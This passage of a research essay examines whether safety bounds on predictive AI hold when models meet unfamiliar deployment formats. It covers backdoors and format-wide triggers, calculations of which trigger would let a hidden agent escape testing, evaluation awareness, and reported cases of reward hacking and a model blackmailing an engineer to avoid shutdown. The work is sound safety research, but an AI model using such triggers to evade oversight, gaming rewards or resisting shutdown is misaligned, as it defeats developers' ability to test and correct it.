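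- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random initial parameters.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band.

At any training step, the probability that the predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. To get this probability, multiply the chance that the predictor is in a given band by the chance that a trained predictor in that band is dangerous, then add the products over all bands. The chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and the chances of being in each band add up to 1. If, in each band, at most one random network in a billion is dangerous, and training favours dangerous ones by a factor of at most 1,000, the bound is one in a million.

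Training can move networks from high-loss to low-loss bands to any extent without affecting this result. It affects the result only if it favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones with the same loss. Bengio and colleagues expect little such bias, because their training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a predictor for what happens after people read its answers. They express the requirement as a symmetry, in which swapping equally probable futures must leave the training process unchanged.

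In one of their examples, a number drifts up or down at random, and each published forecast influences the drift. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down cannot steer the number to +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't prevent this.

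Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a particular harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

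Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell for a real system. Researchers could test a claimed value by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding several would refute a claim that the value is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

### Safety relative to the posterior

Bengio and colleagues say that their approach turns generalising from training to deployment into an optimisation problem. In ordinary pretraining, the data don't define an honest prediction for an input that never occurs, but the posterior gives a definite answer to any question that the prior allows, including questions about a chat template invented after the dataset was complete. Bringing the predictor closer to that answer takes more computation but no more data.

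This defines the target better, but the prior and the dataset now have to supply what deployment data would have supplied. Harm in the theorem is also measured by the posterior's own estimate. Suppose a new booking tool charges the customer's card on every call, and nothing in the dataset suggests that it would. A predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would allow the calls and still count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues say that their results do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

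The training loss is an average over a chosen distribution of questions, so the predictor could answer every question about a very rare format wrongly and still be extremely close to its target on average. The rare-input bound has the same limitation. The accuracy argument avoids this problem by assuming convergence in deployment. The safety theorem does not need that assumption, so its protection against new formats depends entirely on the size of C_bad and R_shell.

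### Whether factual statements generalise

The design should make some layout changes harmless. Before training, contextualization rewrites every source as a statement with a definite truth value. A forum post about the Sunday ferry becomes "a user wrote on this date that the 8:15 ferry runs on Sundays", which Bengio and colleagues call a communication act. They reserve factual syntax, such as "the 8:15 ferry runs on Sundays", for measurements, proofs, the results of computations and hypotheses. Contextualization could also rewrite a chat message or tool result, which would remove its markers and keep its content. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but have not built it.

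The honest answers depend on factual syntax, but outside mathematics and science nearly all the data are communication acts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that factual syntax may therefore fail in subjects where the predictor has rarely seen it. They reply that training includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data. Whenever someone asserts a claim, the Explainer's proposals must include the statement that the claim is true. If a forum post says that the 8:15 ferry runs on Sundays, for example, the predictor must assign a probability to that claim in factual syntax as part of explaining the post. The predictor therefore gets practice with factual syntax in every subject that people write about.

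They also assume that hypotheses containing facts should compress the data better than hypotheses only about what people say, because a single fact can explain what many people say in many places. The second assumption is that the meaning of factual syntax should carry over to sentences the predictor has never seen, because sentences are built from familiar parts.

The reply shows where the training signal would come from, but the signal is indirect. In a subject without measurements, the predictor's estimate of a fact affects the loss only through how well it explains what people wrote. A network could learn to treat "the ferry runs on Sundays" as meaning "most people would say so" and do nearly as well in that subject. Bengio and colleagues expect that reading to fail elsewhere, because the same words must also fit measurements, translations and contradictions. They say researchers need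 to validate these assumptions, and suggest comparing a predictor's answers to paired questions in the two kinds of syntax.

The theorem's exclusions matter for deployment formats. It does not cover prompt injection, where hostile text in a web page or tool result is meant to redirect the system, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It also does not cover misuse, interactions between several predictors, or harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The theorem does not apply to today's chatbots and coding agents either, because the design does not start from a pretrained language model and excludes rewards based on the effects of answers.

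### One error across a whole format

The sparsity argument depends on how many independent errors a harm requires, which Bengio and colleagues define as the effective number of independent deviations that must occur together. They don't discuss a deviation that covers an entire format.

Suppose the chatbot's developers adopt a new chat template. A guardrail predictor that judges everything after the new marker to be harmless would make all 10,000 errors, but a single feature of the network would cause them. If 1% of predictors in a band had that feature, the dangerous share would be 1% instead of 10^−20,000. Their argument therefore doesn't show that a single format-wide deviation is rare, even though it produces as many wrong answers as the coordinated pattern that the argument does cover.

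Their appendix contains a formula that shows the same weakness. In an idealised band, a predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any of d directions, and m of these matter for the harm. Suppose a predictor is dangerous only if at least a share v of its squared error falls on those m directions. The dangerous share of the band is then at most

exp(−(d/2) × D(v ‖ m/d))

where D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and m/d. With d = 10,000, m = 10 and v = 0.01, the bound is about 3 × 10^−31. It is that small because the harmful directions would normally receive only 0.1% of the error. If they normally received 1%, D would be zero and the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. A format that training never scores can have this effect, because errors there cost nothing.

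Bengio and colleagues note that an untrained predictor that gives every harm a probability near 50% is unlikely to produce a dangerously low estimate by chance. But their guardrail uses the difference between the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and the probability if it withholds it. If the predictor knew nothing about a format and gave 50% for both, the difference would be zero, and a guardrail with any threshold above zero would release every answer in that format. This failure could result from ignorance of a single format, without any planning or coordination.

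How much harm a guardrail failure causes depends on what the guardrail supervises. If it checks an agent that already tends to propose harmful actions, failing throughout one format is enough to cause harm. If the harm requires the predictor's own answers to, for example, persuade operators to switch off monitoring, those answers must also fit together into a plan, and the sparsity argument is much more convincing.

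Developers could reduce the gap by dividing the minimum share of training reserved for safety questions among the formats they plan to use. A format nobody had planned for would still get no share.

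## Does trained behaviour carry over to new formats?

A format left out of training is dangerous only if the model behaves differently in it. Defenders of the rare-input argument expect the model to use the same honest prediction mechanism in every format, while critics think training doesn't determine how the model behaves in formats it didn't cover. Experiments can partly test this by comparing the same model's behaviour in two formats when it hasn't been trained to behave differently in them.

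None of the experiments below involved a known inner agent. They can show that a model is less accurate or less careful in an unfamiliar format, but such a change enlarges the deviation set only if an inner agent causes it.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

The smallest unfamiliar input is a single token. Developers fix a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read, separately from training, so some tokens hardly ever appear in the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found a set of tokens that made the early OpenAI models GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail in previously undocumented ways. Many of them made the output unpredictable where it should have been repeatable, and one model reliably insulted Watkins. Land and Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe such tokens as nearly or entirely absent from training.

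The failures look like the noise that the essay *FAQ* predicts for inputs far from the training text, since insulting a researcher serves no visible goal, though critics of the rare-input argument can cite them as a small example of what worries them.

Post-training evidently left much of the odd behaviour of GPT-3 models on these tokens unchanged. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that the base models' responses to the tokens correlated with those of the fine-tuned "Instruct" versions, closely enough to match several Instruct models to the base models they came from. Newer models have the problem too. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, links to tests in which two newer models, asked to repeat a string, mistook the token "Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

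Like an anomalous token, a chat marker that developers add after pretraining starts out with little or no training, but post-training then presents it many times. Anomalous tokens are therefore a better guide to formats that post-training also missed than to chat markers.

### When a predictor reads its own output

A predictor can also go wrong on text that looks familiar. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model trained on records that show the trades and profits, but not what the expert knew, correctly learns that half the trades are purchases and that every trade makes money.

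When the model trades for itself, it buys half the time regardless of what the stock is about to do, so it loses money on half its trades. It still predicts a profit after every trade. In the records, a purchase was evidence that the price would rise, and the model treats its own purchases the same way. Douglas and colleagues describe a similar error in language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". That guess becomes part of its next input, and because people who name a paper's author usually know who it is, the model becomes more confident that Maxwell wrote it.

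The trader example does not fully support either side. The input "about to trade, then bought" is as common in use as in training, so M in the ratio rule is 1, and any cap on deviations carries over unchanged. But accuracy does not carry over. The model's excess loss was zero on the records and is infinite in use, because it gave a loss-making trade no probability. A predictor that was perfect on the records and has no inner agent can therefore be badly wrong in deployment even though every input is familiar. Defenders can fairly reply that the bound does not guarantee accuracy once the model's own actions have changed the world.

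Their second example is a three-round game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its developers then ask it to continue as a winning player would. Random players win a quarter of the time after opening with a diamond and half the time after opening with a heart, so only a third of winners opened with a diamond. The model therefore opens with a diamond in a third of its games. It wins two thirds of its games, but would win them all if it always opened with a diamond.

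The model avoids the best opening because most players in its data would have failed to take advantage of it. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not remove it.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions does remove it, along with the trader's error. In the card game, half of the first model's winning games open with a diamond, so a model retrained on those wins opens with a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise the share to two thirds, four fifths and eight ninths. Developers do something similar when they turn a language model into an assistant by training it on its own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why such training improves models.

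### The same request in chat and with tools

Most safety tests put questions to a model in chat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers need not indicate what an agent built on the same model would do. A test might describe in a few sentences an AI that learns it will be retired, and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to notice the news in an email among unrelated messages, and it could act on the news without being offered a choice. The agent differs from the questioned model in its inputs, possible actions, feedback and internal processing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence that these differences matter is preliminary.

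In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) directly compared chat and tool use. They gave each of five models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, once in plain chat and once with tools that could, for example, start a bank transfer or change a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against 20 rules, one of which flags a transfer with no approval ticket. The rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless requests, so false alarms explain little of the results below.

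Their main measure is how often requests the model refused in chat still led to an unsafe tool call. The table also gives this rate, calculated from their published rates, for requests the model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
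| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusals carry over to some extent. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the chat version of the request. For Qwen and Command-R, the difference is small enough that chance could explain it. Command-R also looks safer than it is. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

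Only the tool versions name particular tools, so the wording changed along with the format, and Gupta and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the tools alone. Some of the gap is probably due to wording, since models are often sensitive to small changes of wording within a single format. Adding a few sentences of safety reminders to the system prompt cut the rate of unsafe calls on requests the model had refused in chat from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, but Qwen's rate was still 39%.

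Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for the shared mechanism that defenders assume. In each model, they found the direction in its internal activity that best separates harmful from harmless requests in chat, and measured how strongly prompts activated it. This signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls and 13% of Llama's, mostly because the model stopped calling tools. Of the calls the five models still made, between 80% and 96% were unsafe.

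They also recomputed the direction from prompts with tools. Its cosine similarity to the chat direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was between 0.74 and 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but 0.39 in Command-R and 0.21 in Llama. So the two formats share part of the refusal mechanism, to a degree that varies by model. Post-training adds the refusal of harmful requests, so this result is only indirect evidence about whether honest prediction has a single mechanism.

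*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared what six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, said with what they did in the same run. All six contradicted their words with their actions at least sometimes. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data-protection rules, yet it had called the tools that fetch and export the protected clinical data. There were 219 such cases even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool.

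When a model refuses in words while doing the forbidden thing, two habits that developers trained separately, refusing in text and calling tools when asked, explain the mismatch more simply than a scheming plan does. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which the model wrote after its last tool call, so in some cases it may have refused only after seeing what the tool returned. They also found that models attempted forbidden calls just as often when software was blocking them. An agent following the decision rule would have little reason to keep trying, although a model learned of the blocking only when a call failed.

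### Safety training in one format

These comparisons tested models as their developers had released them. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic started with a misaligned model and tested whether ordinary safety training would fix it. The model had become misaligned through reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by making a coding task's tests pass without doing the task. The safety training was reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses in production. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the graders saw only the answers.

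MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that the model afterwards behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. Nobody had planted a trigger to cause this difference. Developers who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

The study is better evidence that corrective training can miss a format than that a new format creates a hidden goal, though critics can take it as proof that good behaviour in one format is a poor guide to behaviour in another. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the hacking, so the misbehaviour did not come from predictive loss. The agentic format was also not simply new to the model, because reward hacking happens on tasks, which have more in common with agentic work than with conversation. The model may therefore have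 gone on misbehaving in the kind of setting where misbehaviour had been rewarded.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern in a simpler setting. Earlier work had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to answer the same questions in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from below 2.1% to 31.2%.

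They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. This worked much better, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without it. The conversations produced errors for gradient descent to correct in chat but none in code, so it mostly corrected the chat behaviour. An inner agent could survive training in the same way.

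MacDiarmid and colleagues substantially reduced misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment can return when the model sees the instruction again. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that described this behaviour. When later given the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own outputs, and 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's.

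### When chat training does reach agents

Anthropic's later work gives defenders their best evidence. In fictional test scenarios, models from its Claude 4 family sometimes took extreme actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues attribute this to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think the model fell back on expectations from pretraining and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, as much science fiction contains AIs that behave badly. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

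If that explanation is right, the model wrote the blackmail because it predicted that text would come next, just as it would predict threats in a villain's speech. A model could then do serious harm in an unfamiliar format with no excess loss and an empty deviation set. So the rare-input bound wouldn't be enough to make a model safe, though this isn't evidence against the bound itself.

Training on the unfamiliar format helped less than one would expect. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in scenarios similar to the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. A dataset of ordinary chats did equally well with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.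 In these chats, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the AI had no tools and faced no dilemma itself.

Behaviour learned in chat can transfer to agentic tasks, but the content of the chats matters a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. A model that has learned the reasons behind a behaviour may carry it from one format to the other. This supports the generalisation premise for values that developers deliberately taught. Like other good behaviour in tests, it doesn't show whether a patient inner agent is present.

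The training format had some effect of its own. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to chat training environments, although the tools didn't help with the user's request, and made the system prompts more varied. Agentic misbehaviour fell substantially. However, a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reports more concerning behaviour across a wide range of simulated deployments.

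### Behaviour tied to the wrong features

Trained habits can also depend on accidental features of the training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example from Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Chunky Post-Training*. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", the model answers that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 13. The researchers trace such failures to developers assembling post-training data from separate collections, each with its own typical phrasing and layout. The model learns to correct people when a question has a certain form, whether or not they are wrong.

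Murray and colleagues built a program that searches for prompts on which a model misapplies a habit. Of the 75 prompts it returned for each model and habit, 52% made Haiku 4.5 contradict the user wrongly, against 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the program searched for failures, these rates don't estimate how often users meet the problem. But when they reworded the prompts and sampled many answers, average failure rates were generally still in the tens of per cent. In Tülu 3, a model whose developers published all their data, they traced several failures to particular patterns in the data, and many of those patterns survived later reinforcement learning.

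Good behaviour can also become unsafe when it carries over unchanged, because some new situations call for different behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested them in settings where the same behaviour is wrong. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

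Both results can be explained without an inner agent, but they weaken one of the defenders' assumptions, that a model which has learned a behaviour has also learned when to apply it.

### What post-training does to the bound

Developers could address much of this concern by training on the formats they deploy, and they largely do. The second bound, which comes from fine-tuning with log loss, holds only until reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning covers the same formats but applies a different training pressure.

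Under log loss, every deviation costs something. Under reinforcement learning, the cost of a bad action is whatever reward it forfeits. Let S be the gap between the best average reward that any model could earn and the average reward this model earns. If each instance of some bad behaviour forfeits at least r, then

share of tasks with the behaviour ≤ S / r

The reasoning is the same as for L / d. With S = 0.02 and r = 0.5, the behaviour can occur in at most 4% of tasks. But if the grader doesn't detect the behaviour, r is zero and the formula gives no limit.

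Training can even give extra reward to an unwanted behaviour. Suppose developers give an agent that rebooks ferry passengers a reward of 1 whenever a checking program finds no passenger without a seat. Honest rebooking passes 80% of the time, because some sailings are full, while deleting the stranded passengers from the list always passes. Deletion earns 0.2 more on average, so it becomes more common as training brings the model closer to the best possible reward. If the agent had instead been trained to predict a careful human clerk's records, deleting passengers would have raised its loss.

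This is why the reward-hacking study doesn't refute the rare-input argument, and why the argument gives little reassurance about models like the one in that study. Developers could measure the log loss again after reinforcement learning, but the result would bound deviations only on pretraining text, and people use the model on other inputs.

Retraining a model on its own actions also moves it away from prediction. In the card game, the retrained model stops imitating random players and plays to win. Its developers want this, and it does no harm in a game with a well-chosen reward. But the rare-input argument assumed that the model gained nothing from steering events, and a reward for outcomes gives it an incentive to steer them.

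Post-training doesn't overwrite all earlier training, either. The Instruct models kept the anomalous behaviour of their base models, and Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements from before reinforcement learning lasted through it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) took agents that choose a tool at each step and trained them first for safety, then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains survived the second stage. The researchers had predicted that safety would degrade dramatically, as it had in earlier work on chat models.

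Those gains survived a later stage of training in the same agentic setting, so the paper doesn't test transfer to a new format. It does suggest that a property can last through training that doesn't push directly against it. This would apply whether pretraining had produced an honest predictor or a patient inner agent.

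## Can a model use the format itself as its trigger?

An inner agent waiting for a safe moment to act would need some sign that training and testing were over. Defenders of the rare-input argument expect the agent to treat the opportunity itself as that sign, while critics worry about any input unlike the training text. If a deployment format reliably shows that the model is in use, the agent's chosen trigger is the new format, so the two positions agree.

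To use the format itself as its trigger, a model would have to tie its behaviour to something as broad as a layout and recognise real use without being taught to. Researchers have tested both abilities, but they know much less about whether a model that recognised real use would act on it.

### A trigger that covers a whole format

In the running example, the bound caps the deviation set at one training input in five million. Suppose one pretraining input in a hundred million follows a tool result in the layout the ferry company's assistant uses, and the agent deviates on every such input. Its deviation set is then a twentieth of the maximum size. But if 95% of the assistant's inputs in deployment follow such a tool result, the trigger is 95 million times as common there as in pretraining, and the model deviates almost all the time.

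Gradient descent would be a bigger obstacle for this agent than the bound. A pretraining run of ten trillion inputs would contain 100,000 of these deviations, which is probably enough for gradient descent to remove whatever caused them. A trigger that never occurred in pretraining, such as a marker that developers added later, would avoid this problem.

Post-training and testing come next, and they also use the deployed format. To survive until release, an agent would need a trigger that was rare in all three stages and common afterwards. The table gives invented shares for three possible triggers.

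| Trigger | Pretraining documents | Post-training and test conversations | Conversations in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker that opens the user's turn | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A transcript of more than 200,000 tokens | 0 | 0.01% | 5% |
| A stated date at least a year after the model's release | 0 | 0.1% | 0 at release, 100% a year later |

The rare-input bound is the same for all three triggers, since none occurs in pretraining. But an agent that used the marker would deviate in every test, and developers would notice immediately. The long transcript is a much better trigger for the agent, because 1,000 tests would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and the agent would then deviate in one in twenty real conversations after deployment. An agent that used the date would have to wait a year, and 1,000 tests would have about a 63% chance of including it.

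Novelty relative to pretraining is therefore not enough for a format-wide trigger, unless the agent's deviations are too subtle for testers to notice.

### Behaviour that researchers tied to a cue

Security researchers call a hidden rule of this kind a backdoor. A model with a backdoor produces an attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. In 2024, a team led by Hubinger trained such models and called them sleeper agents. Dubiński and colleagues report that the triggered behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Ordinary safety training therefore doesn't reliably remove a conditional behaviour that a model already has. Because Hubinger's team taught the models this behaviour on purpose, the result doesn't show how often training would produce one by accident.

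Jan Betley and others showed in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) that a model can use a format as its trigger. Their dataset, which Dubiński and colleagues reused, mixes 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, with about 3,000 harmless examples. Each of the 90 questions tells the model to put its answer between a start tag and an end tag. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a request included the tag instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

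This looks like the switching model, but here log loss rewarded the switch, whereas it would penalise an inner agent's deviations. The tagged examples made up about 3% of the fine-tuning data, and a model that answered them in Hitler's persona predicted them well. The experiment shows that a network can learn a behaviour that appears only in a particular format, but it leaves open whether predictive loss would ever produce a deviation triggered that way.

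A model can also generalise a trigger beyond its training examples. Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes that included a poisonous ingredient whenever they included fish, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to someone who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers when the same questions had no connection to the sea. The fine-tuning data contained only recipes, so the model had generalised from fish dishes to other topics connected with the sea.

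Nobody could have listed all of these triggers by reading the data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to the Hitler data, using a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters in roleplay. This mostly worked when the system prompt was absent. When it was present, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time, and they did so at substantial rates even under a prompt that told them never to adopt unexpected characters. A prompt asking for funny roleplay had no effect on some of the fine-tuned models but made others claim to be Hitler 90% of the time, though the models differed only in their random training seed.

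A trigger can be a property of the whole conversation, such as its length. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that a user could set off by continuing to talk. Once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model produced the attacker's output format 78.1% of the time and correctly leaked the conversation history 75.0% of the time. An agent transcript can pass 700 tokens within a few steps. A trigger that required both a particular token and a minimum length was harder to teach, and after simple training the model often responded to the token alone. An inner agent that needed two conditions at once might also act when only one was met, and so deviate early enough for someone to catch it.

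*You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists other possible triggers from earlier work, including short strings scattered across a conversation and fine-tuning the model. A fine-tuning trigger would matter to developers who release a model for others to adapt, because testing the released version would never activate it.

A trigger does not need its own dedicated parts of the network. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Théo Lasnier and others on backdoors that make a model switch language. In that work, the attention heads (components that gather information from earlier tokens) that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with the heads that normally encode the output language. This weakens one reason for expecting honest prediction to carry over to new formats, because parts of the network that serve every format can also serve a trigger.

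A cue can also become a trigger without an attacker. In one case Murray and colleagues collected, a user wrote a short list of plans for different kinds of weather, each beginning with "if", and GPT-5.1 replied with a computer program. The cause was probably again a correlation in the post-training data, in this case between repeated "if" clauses and requests for code.

### Dates and the end of the training data

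A date is the simplest example of a trigger that becomes common only with time. Pretraining data has a cutoff, and most of the text a deployed model receives about current events was written after it. A model that could roughly estimate its cutoff could treat anything later as a sign that it is deployed.

Pretraining alone gives models a rough idea of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) inferred an implicit current year for 13 models from the verb tenses they associate with different years. On average, this year was within 0.85 years of the end of the model's training data. For GPT-J-6B, whose data ended in September 2020, it was 2019.

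With an error of ten months, this sense of time is too imprecise to distinguish a message written three months after the model's data ended from one written before. A message written three years after would be much easier to distinguish, but by then every conversation would meet the condition. These results are about associations between words, and a model that tends to put verbs in the right tense won't necessarily behave differently once its data are out of date.

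### Telling tests from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about its source. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one can do little better than chance for another.

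They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. In an earlier benchmark by Joe Needham and others, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. This suggests that agent formats don't hide the difference between tests and real use, even though they are among the rarest formats in pretraining text.

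An agent would care less about the average case than about the few it could be sure of. Suppose the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, and the agent accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaking a test for real use. It would then recognise about 9% of real conversations with an AUROC of 0.89, and about 2% with 0.76. If nine out of ten apparent opportunities are tests, an opportunity that the agent classifies as real would be real about 91% of the time with the AUROC of 0.89. Under the decision rule, the agent would then deviate if the gain exceeded about a tenth of the loss, whereas an agent that could not tell tests from real use would need a gain of nine times the loss.

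The bell curves are an assumption, and averages of five yes-or-no answers are too coarse to show whether real models are that confident in a minority of cases. The models also answered a direct question about finished transcripts, which is easier than noticing a test halfway through a task.

Some of the measured ability has little to do with tests. Li and colleagues found that which model had written the assistant's side accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the models rated real transcripts. Every judge, including those from other companies, rated transcripts written by Claude models as most like real use. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model did not remove the effect.

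### Which cues models use

Small models rely heavily on layout. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations. For models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial-looking details, such as invented website names. For models of around 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or considering why someone would ask the question.

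A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured how much each token affected the classification in two models from one family. In the smaller model, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect, compared with about 45% in the larger one. Rewriting the prompts to remove typical test wording changed the smaller model's verdict 59.5% of the time and the larger model's 48%. Both models are small, so extrapolating to the largest ones is risky, but the trend suggests that a bigger model would use a new format as one clue among many.

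Tests on larger models support the same conclusion. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used automated audits, in which one AI invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools while another AI responds. They placed the AI under test inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, so that the system prompt, tool definitions and reminders matched those in real use. Then they gave the same AI an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time.

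| Model under test | Audit judged more realistic, ordinary audit | Audit judged more realistic, inside the real product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Copying the format helped with one model but hardly at all with the others. The remaining cues must lie in the content, such as how the simulated user writes or how conveniently the wrongdoing turns up. Having the AI under test criticise each simulated message before the audit continued also helped, raising the rate across a wider set of scenarios from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the audits with only 20 real transcripts from each of two sources. They regard such a direct comparison as close to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

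These results favour the defenders' view in one respect. Once developers copy the deployed format into their tests, an agent could no longer tell tests from real use by format and would have to judge by content. But it would often judge correctly, so copying the format protects much less than developers might hope.

### What pretraining contributes

Most of these studies used models that had already gone through post-training. The rare-input argument concerns pretraining, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined that stage in two Olmo models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes trained on the purely pretrained versions could already separate test prompts from real user prompts, and they improved considerably after supervised fine-tuning.

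Predictive training rewards a model for distinguishing exam questions from casual requests, because the two have different continuations. It can therefore teach the model to recognize the format, as a format-wide trigger requires, but it doesn't similarly reward attaching a goal to that distinction. A probe can detect any consistent difference between two sets of prompts, including topic and style, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model has a concept of being tested.

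### A signal outside the text

A model might be able to detect training without using the input. Some developers use dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. They switch it off when the model is in use. A network that could detect dropout could therefore distinguish training from use, whatever the format.

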